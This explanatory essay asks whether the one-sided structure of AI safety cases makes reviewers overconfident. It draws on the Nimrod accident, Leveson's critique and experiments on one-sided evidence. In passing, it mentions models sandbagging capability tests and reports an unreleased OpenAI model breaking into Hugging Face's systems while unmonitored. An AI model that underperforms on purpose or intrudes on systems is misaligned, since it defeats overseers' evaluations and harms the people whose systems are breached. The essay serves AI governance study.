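# How the one-sided structure of AI safety cases may bias the reviewers who assess them

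## What a safety case is and who judges it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The organisation that builds or runs the system normally writes it, and somebody else, often a regulator, uses it to decide whether the system may operate. The British nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965, eight years after a fire at the Windscale reactor. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces its spread to offshore oil, railways and high-rise housing, each time after a disaster. The idea was that regulators could set the goal, while the people closest to a fast-changing system were better placed to work out how to meet it and to argue that they had. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been adapting safety cases to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day).

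A safety case is written to show that a system is safe, and the format reserves no comparable space for an argument that it isn't. Engineers know that a safety case can become mere paperwork, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft found. For AI, the concern is whether a document built to persuade leaves reviewers more confident than its evidence warrants and, if so, whether a different layout would help. Reviewers here means anyone who must judge a safety case without having written it, such as a regulator's staff, an auditor, an outside evaluator or a company board.

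### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives are the standard the system has to meet, and the top claim is that it meets them, for instance that "deployment does not pose unacceptable risk". In the paper's illustration, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument breaks the top claim into successively narrower subclaims until they are specific enough for evidence such as test results to bear on them directly. The case holds only within its scope, which specifies who can use the system, with which safeguards and for how long. The paper's sketch allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software. If the model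 improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

Reviewers of a safety case should presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. This presumption is the format's built-in safeguard against one-sidedness, because a gap in the argument should count against the developer. Reviewers may not treat gaps that way in practice.

Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram, in one of two notations. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has the three kinds of element it is named after. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has six kinds of element (goals, strategies, solutions, context, assumptions and justifications) and two kinds of connector. GSN goals roughly correspond to CAE claims, and GSN solutions to CAE evidence.

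*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) and relies mainly on two kinds of argument step. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. For example, the claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk is split into claims that each listed route to harm poses none. Substitution replaces a claim with one that is easier to test. For example, the claim that the system is bad at finding software vulnerabilities is replaced with the claim that it fails a set of test problems. The list may omit a route, or the test problems may not represent real work, so CAE attaches a side-claim to the step stating that the list is complete or that the tests are representative. The diagram can also include defeaters, which are recorded reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument.

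### The cyber template

The template that Goemans and colleagues published is a useful running example because its structure is complete enough to critique. Its top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the two subclaims beneath it. The first is that, in any realistic setting and "even absent safeguards", the system would not "uplift" people who carry out conventional cyberattacks (make them more capable). The second is "The AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks".

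Under the subclaim about conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, a technically minded non-expert uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, and the developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Nobody can test that directly, so the developer uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden string, and sets a score that corresponds to an apprentice's ability. The claim stands if the model scores below it, provided that the challenges resemble real attacks and the testers tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do. The developer also has to rule out sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. The template includes a side-claim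 that weak testing and sandbagging are the only important ways to underestimate the model, but leaves it as an assumption without evidence.

The subclaim about novel attacks rests on three pieces of evidence: monitoring for new kinds of attack, a commitment to revise the safety case if any appear, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. The missing argument matters because all three items describe what the developer will do if the claim turns out to be false, and a hurried reader could easily mistake them for reasons to think it true.

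By late 2026 leading developers could no longer make this argument for their strongest models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model met the Critical threshold for cyber capability in its risk policy, the Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Such a model would uplift an attacker if it had no safeguards, so the subclaim about conventional attacks fails, because it must hold "even absent safeguards". Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview could also find severe software vulnerabilities automatically, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

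The top claim might still be true of such models, but the developer would have to support it with an argument other than inability. Goemans and colleagues name two alternatives: control, where safeguards prevent the harm, and trustworthiness, where the model could do harm but consistently behaves well. Developers can also be wrong about what a model is unable to do. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports, from the chief scientist's account, that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

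### What "one-sided" can mean

People who call safety cases one-sided may be objecting to the wording of the claim, the choice of evidence or the interests of the author. They often treat these as one problem, but each calls for a different remedy.

The cyber template puts the claim that deployment "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" at the top, and everything beneath it is meant to support it. The same boxes and arrows could be used to argue the opposite, that deployment does pose unacceptable risk, with the best available support for that claim.

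Selection of evidence is harder to fix. Goemans and colleagues list as a defeater that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on, perhaps because of commercial pressure to deploy. A notation could include a required box for unfavourable results, and reviewers would notice if it were empty, but it could not show them which tests nobody ran. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote in 2024 that safety cases need searches for evidence that a system is unsafe as well as evidence that it is safe. It added that such a search should be trusted only if there is reason to think it reliable, for example because the people attacking the system are capable and have good incentives. Those conditions depend on staffing and pay, and including them in a diagram does not ensure that they are met.

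The developer has an interest in approval, however the argument is diagrammed. Changing that incentive requires a different author, a different funder or a legal penalty. So if reviewers do turn out to trust safety cases too much, the remedy depends on which kind of one-sidedness is responsible. Redesigning the diagram, for example, would not help if the bias came entirely from selective testing.

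### Too confident, or unable to tell

*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim in CAE as a true-or-false statement, but a reviewer can believe it with more or less confidence. Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who announces that tomorrow will be sunny. If such announcements have been wrong one time in twenty, we should be 95% confident in the next one.

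Small doubts add up quickly in a long argument. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of the cyber template with seven components, all of which had to hold. They found that 95% confidence in the fragment's conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in every component (0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95). A reader who is 95% sure of each of seven independent steps should be only about 70% sure of the conclusion, and is overconfident if they finish 95% sure.

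Overconfidence means stating more confidence than one's record of being right justifies. It is a failure of calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the judgement proves correct. Discrimination is the separate skill of rating sound cases above flawed ones, whatever one's general level of confidence.

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 safety cases, of which 80 are sound and 20 are flawed. She gives 60 of them a 99% chance of being sound and the other 40 a 90% chance. Her average confidence is about 95%, but only 80% of the cases are sound, so she is overconfident by about 15 points. She can still partly tell sound cases from flawed ones, since 54 of the 60 she rated higher are sound (90%), compared with 26 of the other 40 (65%).

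Now give her a format so discouraging that she takes 15 points off everything. Her ratings become 84% and 75%, the average is about 80%, and overall her overconfidence has gone. But the cases stand in exactly the same order as before, and she is no better at spotting the flawed ones. What happens to her approvals depends on how high the bar is:

| Confidence needed for approval | Approvals with the original ratings | Approvals after the 15-point drop |
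|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100, of which 20 flawed | 100, of which 20 flawed |
| 80% | 100, of which 20 flawed | 60, of which 6 flawed |
| 95% | 60, of which 6 flawed | none |

With the approval threshold at 70%, the pessimism changes no decisions. At 95%, it blocks everything, including all 80 sound systems. It might help only at 80%, where it blocks 14 flawed systems but also 26 sound ones, which a regulator may or may not consider a good trade. A board that noticed the general pessimism and lowered its threshold by 15 points would make the same decisions as before.

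With a format that helps the reviewer see flaws, she might still put 60 cases in her top group at 99% confidence, but only 2 of them would be flawed instead of 6. With the approval bar at 95%, she would approve as many systems as she originally did but let through a third as many bad ones. An experiment that reports only a drop in reviewers' confidence therefore can't show that a new format is better.

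### Who writes and reads these documents in 2026

Frontier AI developers write their own safety cases, though they call few of their documents by that name. The closest example from a leading company is probably Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer never intended, sets out eight numbered claims and a "core argument". The report falls under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company describes as a voluntary framework. OpenAI has gone further in its recommendations. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Full safety cases are still far off, and the paper calls them an "aspirational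 north star".

California and the European Union place related requirements on AI developers, but neither obliges them to lay out their reasoning as claims, arguments and evidence. California's rules are in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, and the EU's are in its AI Act and the accompanying Code of Practice. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces the risks that the Californian and European rules cover. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three US bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but Congress has passed none of them. In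 Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists independent verification of safety claims and safety evidence before release among the gaps in current rules.

The readers are a mixed group that will soon grow. Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and have scheduled board reviews for January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The agreement is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Some outside evaluators already do this work, sometimes with little information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings"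 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's own report.

These readers receive some unfavourable evidence along with the advocacy. Anthropic's report disclosed that filters against bioweapons requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). SC Media noted that the company had also raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents that involved its models. OpenAI's announcement about Astra was itself an unfavourable finding. One-sidedness in practice is a matter of degree, and some of it comes from how the material is arranged. The misalignment section of Anthropic's report admits that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that tests may miss some kinds of misalignment. These admissions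 appear under the heading "Limitations", after eight claims that support a finding of low risk.

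## The charge that safety cases mislead, and the engineers' replies

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and reached a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, finished about eighteen months before the fire. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. Both critics and defenders of safety cases still use this example in their arguments.

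Haddon-Cave's executive summary, which a training company reprints as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, names three organisations that worked on the Nimrod's safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, the Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review that appears in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

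The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists the errors in the safety case. The safety case stated that the part of the aircraft where the fire broke out had fire detection and suppression, but it had neither. It stated that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines started, but crews used it throughout the flight to supply air conditioning. It relied on the pipe's insulation, which had gaps. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although by 2006 the operational aircraft had a leak about once a fortnight.

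Every one of these errors made the aircraft look safer than it was, as one would expect from people who set out to confirm that it was safe. But this pattern is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the people who compiled the list were looking for what the safety case had missed before a fire and had no reason to record places where it had overstated the danger.

### Who failed, the writers or the reviewers?

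BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These included Hazard H73, the danger of a fire started by the hot pipe. At the handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that the job was complete, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open.

The reviewers could have found this out by reading BAE's reports, but the ministry's team put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read them carefully, and signed them off. The team then took over as author for the third phase and classed hazard H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody at the Nimrod's home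 base had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

This makes Nimrod weak evidence that one-sided documents mislead their reviewers. QinetiQ's staff hadn't read the reports, so the reports can't have persuaded them. The reports also listed many open hazards, which would probably have made a careful reader less confident. The reviewers got their false reassurance from a meeting and from the aircraft's long record. The charge fits the writers much better, since they started out believing the aircraft was safe and then documented that belief.

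Haddon-Cave listed a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and a lack of input from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Most have nothing to do with one-sided argument, but the eleventh does. He called safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" because their writers argue that an aircraft is safe when they should be examining why it might not be.

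Haddon-Cave therefore wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", to make clear that they are "about managing risk, not assuming safety". He meant a single concise document for each type of aircraft, which the regulator would own and which aircrew and maintainers would help to write. In current debates about AI, a risk case instead means a document whose author argues that the system is too dangerous. In *Nimrod Review* (2009), a statement issued that December, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The new name didn't last. The current manual of the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the ministry set up after the review, calls them "Air System Safety Cases" and still defines one as a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that an Air System is safe".

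### Leveson's argument

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem with safety cases is their form. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she used the term "safety case" only for an argument about why a system is safe, and she objects to certifying a system on the basis of such an argument.

Her first premise is that evidence of safety can always be found. In slides from around the same time, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she wrote that there is "always a way to argue that something is safe", even if it isn't. For the Nimrod, 30 years of flights were available as evidence. Her second premise is confirmation bias. People look for evidence that fits the goal they have set themselves, and interpret what they find in its favour. An engineer whose job is to show that a system is safe will run the tests likely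 to show it, and may read an ambiguous result as a pass. The last step in her argument is that the reviewer receives a finished case and checks what is in it, and so doesn't notice a hazard that nobody listed.

The second and third steps are about different people. Confirmation bias, as Leveson describes it, affects people who set out to prove safety. The developer's engineers have that goal, but an inspector may not, and may even enjoy finding faults. An inspector could still become overconfident simply because omissions are hard to see, but that is a separate claim about readers and needs its own evidence.

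The slides don't supply it. They cite the Nimrod inquiry, which Leveson says placed "primary responsibility" for the accident on the use of safety cases. That overstates the finding, because Haddon-Cave also blamed design flaws introduced in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, and years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry. The safety case was the best chance to catch the flaws, and the people responsible for it wasted that chance.

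### An assessment by people who were not advocates

Leveson prefers instead to look for ways a system could cause harm. The US Missile Defense Agency tried this on its Ballistic Missile Defense System, a network of radars, command centres and interceptors that separate programmes had developed. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes the procedure, which is based on Leveson's STPA technique.

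The analysts begin with a hazard, such as the accidental launch of an interceptor. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back. Then they take every command in the diagram and consider what would happen if it:

- never came;
- was wrong or unsafe;
- came too early, too late or out of order;
- stopped too soon.

The analysts treat each answer as a hypothesis and check it against the real design. In the paper's fictional example, a launch station might arm a real interceptor while behaving as if it were connected to a simulator. An order to enable firing might also arrive out of sequence with the order to disable it, leaving the system ready to launch when nobody intends it to be. The analysts are finished once they have considered every command in all four ways, and a blank box on the worksheet marks a case they haven't considered.

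According to Leveson, the assessment found so many ways to launch an interceptor by accident that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as its designers intended. For instance, the software might lack instructions for some situation, or two events might happen to coincide. She adds that fault trees, in which engineers work backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it, could not have found these scenarios.

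That is an impressive result, given that the individual programmes already had active safety efforts. But it doesn't show what a neutral reviewer adds. The assessors differed from the programmes' engineers in both role and method, and Leveson credits the method. Advocates using the same worksheets might have found the same scenarios, and a neutral team using fault trees might have missed them. The assessors also weren't outsiders, since Pereira was the agency's own safety officer for the system. Nobody wrote a safety case for the same system at the same time, so we can't tell how many of the scenarios it would have missed.

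### What the engineers answer

Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil and gas for ten years and then helped to design Australia's offshore regulator, replied to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He agrees that confirmation bias matters, and says this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by the regulator. On this view, the safety case and the regulator's challenge are parts of one procedure, and Leveson has judged only the safety case. He also points out that written rules have the same problem she finds in safety cases, because a regulator's claim that a company will be safe if it follows the rules is just as hard to prove.

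The Nimrod case supports Wilkinson on the first point, because hardly anyone challenged the safety case. The weakness of his answer is that it depends entirely on the challenger. He himself notes that British and Australian offshore regulators have had higher status and salaries than their American counterparts. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose research helped to establish modern safety cases, warned in 2008 that regimes need people who can find the flaws in an argument as well as people who can construct one, and that they often overlook the first skill. He also warned that complicated diagrams can make authors and readers overconfident. The Military Aviation Authority now passes on both warnings to the people who write safety cases for military aircraft.

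A second answer is that engineers search for failures before anyone writes the argument. They first carry out a hazard analysis, which lists the ways a system could cause harm, and the safety case has to deal with each of them. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) discusses Haddon-Cave's and Leveson's criticisms and answers that a good safety case must also examine why the system may be unsafe. BAE's analysts had listed the fire hazard that mattered, as H73, before everyone neglected it. But they overlooked a valve that could release fuel just ahead of the compartment where the fire started, even though it had done so during refuelling before. *Probative Blindness* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) identifies the general weakness in this defence. Regulators typically assume that an activity which demonstrates safety would have revealed any danger, but sometimes it would not have.

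Defenders also say that a safety case exposes its reasoning to criticism. For example, Feakins, Habli and Morgan could spot the missing argument about novel attacks in the cyber template for frontier AI because the template's diagram shows how its reasoning connects. The same gap would be much easier to miss in a long report written as ordinary prose. This seems to me the best defence of the format, but it doesn't answer the last step of Leveson's argument. A diagram helps critics challenge the steps it includes, but does much less to reveal a hazard that was left out.

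Finally, defenders blame bad safety cases on poor practice, not on the format itself. Haddon-Cave himself agrees. In his 2017 speech, he called safety cases "invaluable" and said they were here to stay, but warned that they were open to abuse.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors that a safety case should be "balanced", with weaknesses explained openly, such as in the summary. Its list of common problems nevertheless includes a "good news culture", in which writers underplay difficulties or argue them away. The expert judgement they fall back on usually supports the claim, and they sometimes use a calculated accident probability to justify doing nothing, even though the data behind it are poor. These observations come from routine reviews in an industry with decades of practice, so they are harder to dismiss than a single disastrous case. They suggest that writers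 slant their documents even when the guidance asks for balance. They also show that experienced reviewers can notice the slant, though not how often they miss it.

Some of the disagreement is about what a bad safety case implies about the system. In a 2014 exchange on a safety engineers' mailing list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, one contributor pointed out that a system can be acceptably safe even if the argument for it is badly flawed. A reviewer who rejects every poor argument will therefore reject many safe systems. The same contributor objected to Leveson's use of "confirmation bias" for the general tendency to approve too much, and wanted to keep the term to its original meaning.

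Habli, Alexander and Hawkins work at York, where much of the research on safety cases began. In *Safety Cases*, they concede that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible objection and that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. The main review relied on published literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. But few people have measured whether other safety activities work either, so Habli and his colleagues want researchers to ask whether safety cases do better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances.

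Habli and colleagues propose writing down several rival accounts of how safety cases change what engineers do, including some "quite negative" ones, and then seeing which best fits what happens in practice. One account might be that writing a safety case makes engineers understand their system better. A rival might be that it uses up money and attention they could have spent on making the system safer. Habli and colleagues argue that testing whether safety cases have any effect at all would be pointless, because they certainly have some effect, if only that they cost money.

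### The same disagreement over frontier AI

AI researchers have had a shorter version of this argument. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI risk, worries about the frame of arguing for safety. Joshua Clymer, the lead author of an early paper on AI safety cases, thinks that writing one clarifies the writer's thinking. (Clymer and his co-authors have also proposed putting AI systems "on trial", with somebody else arguing the opposite side.)

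Clymer and Greenblatt could both be right. Suppose a developer's staff are building the cyber template and have to write down why capture-the-flag challenges resemble real attacks. They may realise for the first time that they don't have a good reason. They can then design better tests, or find wording that gets around the problem. Clymer's point is about how they would discover the gap. Greenblatt worries about what they would do next, with a launch date approaching and a document that is supposed to conclude that the system is safe. Neither point covers how the finished document affects a reviewer.

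Changing the title doesn't settle the matter for AI either, because the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* still argues that the risk is low. Wilkinson's defence is also harder to apply to AI than to oil platforms, because it depends on a well-paid regulator with the power to refuse. The US has no such regulator for frontier AI, and the companies will hire their own auditors.

### What accidents can show

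An accident inquiry can show that a kind of failure is possible. The Nimrod inquiry showed that three organisations could let a safety case through with the fatal hazard still unassessed, which a defender of safety cases might have doubted. Inquiries also reveal documents that companies normally keep private. But they can't show how often safety cases mislead people, or whether those people would have done better with another method.

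Investigators only look closely at systems that failed. Suppose 1,000 systems have equally shoddy safety cases, and three of them have serious accidents for unrelated reasons. Investigators will find that all three had shoddy safety cases, and the pattern will look damning because it is the same one they would find if the safety cases had caused the accidents. To tell the difference, somebody would have to read a sample of the other 997, and compare systems that had good safety cases with similar ones that had bad ones or none.

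Disasters also happen without safety cases. An explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, and Britain responded by requiring safety cases offshore. A defender can cite Piper Alpha as easily as a critic can cite Nimrod. Accident rates would be better evidence, and Leveson's 2011 paper asserted that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that the North Sea data did not support her claim. But the figures he pointed to began in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore regime started, so they can't be used to compare accident rates before and after it. Major accidents are also so rare that even a large improvement would take a long time to appear in the statistics.

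Hindsight is another problem. Haddon-Cave's team already knew that a fire had started at the hot pipe when they read the Nimrod file, so H73 would have stood out at once. A conscientious reviewer in 2004 would have seen it as one entry in a long list of open hazards on an aircraft that had been flying for decades.

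## What one side's evidence should tell a reader, and what readers take from it

A reviewer who finishes a safety case 95% sure of its conclusion may be right to be that sure. Whether she is biased depends on how sure the evidence should have made her, which depends on how that evidence was chosen. In simple cases, probability theory gives the exact level of confidence the evidence justifies. Economists and psychologists have tested experimentally how close people come to that level after hearing only one side.

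### Five passes out of how many?

Suppose a safe system passes each of a developer's tests with probability 0.9, an unsafe system passes each with probability 0.5, and the tests are independent. A reader initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The developer then shows the reader five passes.

If the developer ran only five tests, a safe system had a 59% chance of passing them all (0.9 to the fifth power), and an unsafe system had a 3% chance (0.5 to the fifth power). Five passes are about 19 times as likely from a safe system, so her belief that the system is safe should rise from 50% to about 95%.

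But suppose the developer ran eight tests and planned to show her any five passes it got. She now needs to know how often each kind of system passes at least five tests out of eight. A safe system almost always does, but an unsafe one also does 36% of the time. Her belief should rise only to about 73%, although she has seen exactly the same five results. The more tests the developer ran, the less the five passes are worth:

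| Tests the developer ran | Chance that a safe system gets at least five passes | Chance that an unsafe system does | What the reader should believe after seeing five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 3% | 95% safe |
| 8 | 99.5% | 36% | 73% safe |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 62% | 62% safe |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99% | 50% safe |

After 20 tests, nearly any system would have five passes to show, and the reader learns nothing from them.

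The 73% is an average over several records that the reader can't tell apart. If the developer had shown her all eight results, she should have been 99% sure of safety after eight passes, 92% after seven, 58% after six and only 13% after five, because five passes and three failures are much more typical of an unsafe system. If she sees only those five passes and takes them at face value, she is 95% sure that the system is safe, although the full record makes that unlikely.

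Real reviewers often don't know how many tests were run, but they should still discount the passes they are shown. A reader who thinks that five tests and eight tests are equally likely should end up about 80% sure. A reader who dismissed the five passes as propaganda and stayed at 50% would be too sceptical, since even the best five results out of eight are some evidence.

The developer in this example never lies, and a reader who knows how it picked the results need not be misled. The psychologist McKenzie makes the same point in *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation* about people who test their own ideas. He argues that a biased search for evidence is inefficient, but that it leads to unjustified confidence only if people forget the bias when they weigh what they found.

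His main example is an experiment by Peter Wason. Participants had to work out a rule that fitted the numbers 2, 4, 6, and could try out other sets of three. Many guessed that the numbers had to go up by two. They tried sets such as 8, 10, 12, heard each time that the set fitted, and confidently announced the wrong rule. The actual rule was any three increasing numbers. It was reasonable to start with sets that fitted their guess, but they were wrong to ignore that they had never tried a set that broke it.

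Leveson argues that engineers who set out to prove a system is safe will find evidence that it is. Even if she is right, a reviewer who knew how the engineers had searched could correct for their bias.

Evidence can also become one-sided without anybody trying to persuade. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (Compte, 2023) models people who discard weak evidence because they can process only so much information. If the evidence for a theory comes in rare, strong pieces and the evidence against it in frequent, weak ones, most of what they keep will favour the theory, whether or not it is true. In the model, people who know about this filter allow for it, and less sophisticated people end up with biased beliefs. Engineers could create the same problem by cutting minor anomalies from a safety case to keep it short.

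### Why hiding results shouldn't pay

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separate papers about sellers who know more than their buyers. Both found that, under certain conditions, a seller gains nothing by hiding bad news, because a sufficiently sceptical buyer assumes the worst about anything the seller doesn't disclose.

In the example of the eight tests, the reader knows that the developer ran eight tests and can show as many of its passes as it likes. At first, seeing five passes makes her 73% sure that the system is safe. A developer with eight passes can raise that to 99% by showing them all, so it does. Anyone who still shows only five must therefore have at most seven, and her belief on seeing five should fall to 61%. A developer with seven passes now does better to show all seven, which makes her 92% sure. That leaves developers with five or six passes,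 so her belief on seeing five should fall to 36%. A developer with six passes then shows all six and raises her belief to 58%. When the reader sees five passes after that, she can conclude that there were exactly five, and she should be only 13% sure that the system is safe. She has learned as much as she would have under a law that required full disclosure.

This happens only if several conditions hold. The reader has to know which results the developer has and what conclusion it wants her to reach. The developer must be able to leave results out but not fake them, and showing them must be no burden to it. It also has to expect her to be this sceptical, because otherwise it would do better to withhold results.

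A reviewer of a safety case knows that the developer wants approval, but she is much less likely to know which tests it ran. This makes a big difference even if she reasons flawlessly. Suppose again that she thinks five tests and eight tests are equally likely. A developer that passed five out of eight can report only its passes and look like one that passed five out of five. A developer that passed six out of eight can do the same by also leaving out one pass, since reporting six would reveal that it ran more than five tests. An ideal sceptic who sees five passes should be 68% sure that the system is safe. If the developer failed three tests, its full record would have justified only 13%. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would not fix this, but requiring developers to register their tests before running them might.

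Disclosure can also do harm. Detailed results from a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons might help somebody make one. A developer then has a good reason to withhold them, so a reader can't assume that it is hiding a failure.

Even when all the conditions hold, people are not sceptical enough. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021) with a two-player game. The first player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The second player then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the first player earned more for a high one. In theory, the first player should report every number except perhaps 1, because the guesser will assume that silence means 1. In practice, first players reported high numbers and often withheld low ones. This worked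 because many guessers overestimated the hidden number.

The guessers improved when they got repeated feedback. Reviewers of AI systems will probably get very little feedback, because an unsafe system may run for a long time before it causes harm that can be traced to a reviewer's mistake.

Benjamin Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020) examined why people make this kind of error. Participants had to estimate an average from a non-random subset of the relevant numbers. Many just averaged the numbers they saw. For many of them, the missing numbers didn't come to mind, and this happened more often when the calculation was more complex. A safety case with hundreds of claims is much more complex than Enke's task.

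### Six legal disputes

Reviewers have to deal with arguments rather than the numbers used in these games. *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) studied people who read only one side of a legal dispute and knew they were missing the other.

The study used six disputes adapted from real ones: two civil, two criminal and two about child custody. In one, a union representative was arrested in a drugstore after he refused to move his conversations with staff to a back room, and he sued the store for false arrest. His side argued that the store had let him talk to staff on the shop floor for three years and had him arrested to intimidate him. The store argued that the union contract allowed it to insist on the back room.

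The first experiment tested 137 students at San Jose State University. All read a paragraph of neutral background on each dispute. One group, the jurors, also read both sides' arguments and voted. The others read one side's arguments or only the background. Everyone then predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff (here including the prosecution in criminal cases and the mother in custody cases) and gave a range they were 90% sure contained the right number.

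Brenner and his colleagues made it as easy as they could for students to allow for the missing side. They told them repeatedly, in writing and aloud, that the jurors had seen both sides. They also told them that chance had decided which side they would read. The arguments contained no facts beyond those in the background, and were fairly easy to guess from it. The students still leaned towards whichever side they had read:

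| What the students read | Predicted votes for the plaintiff, out of 20 | Width of the 90% range, in votes | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 21 |
| Plaintiff's side | 12.3 | 10.5 | 22 |
| Defendant's side | 9.5 | 10.3 | 18 |
| Both sides | 11.3 | 11.1 | 18 |

Students who read one side should have given wider ranges than the jurors, because they had more to be unsure about, but their ranges were slightly narrower. Brenner and colleagues suggest that people feel confident when their information is consistent, and one side's story is more consistent than two opposing ones. As they worked through the disputes without any feedback, the students who lacked part of the evidence also became more confident, while the jurors became less confident.

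However, the ranges given by students who read one side and students who read both differed in width by only about 0.7 votes, while the predictions of students who read opposite sides differed by 2.8 votes. In a second experiment, Stanford students who read both sides gave ranges only 8.8 votes wide. The difference between students at the two universities was therefore about three times as large as the difference between reading one side and reading both.

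Both measures are relevant to safety cases, but the predictions are probably more so. A reviewer who says she is 95% sure a system is safe is placing herself between two opposing conclusions, much as the students did when they predicted the vote. Her range would be something like her answer if she were then asked how far off that 95% could be. If the analogy holds, the effect on predictions, which was the larger of the two, is the one to worry about.

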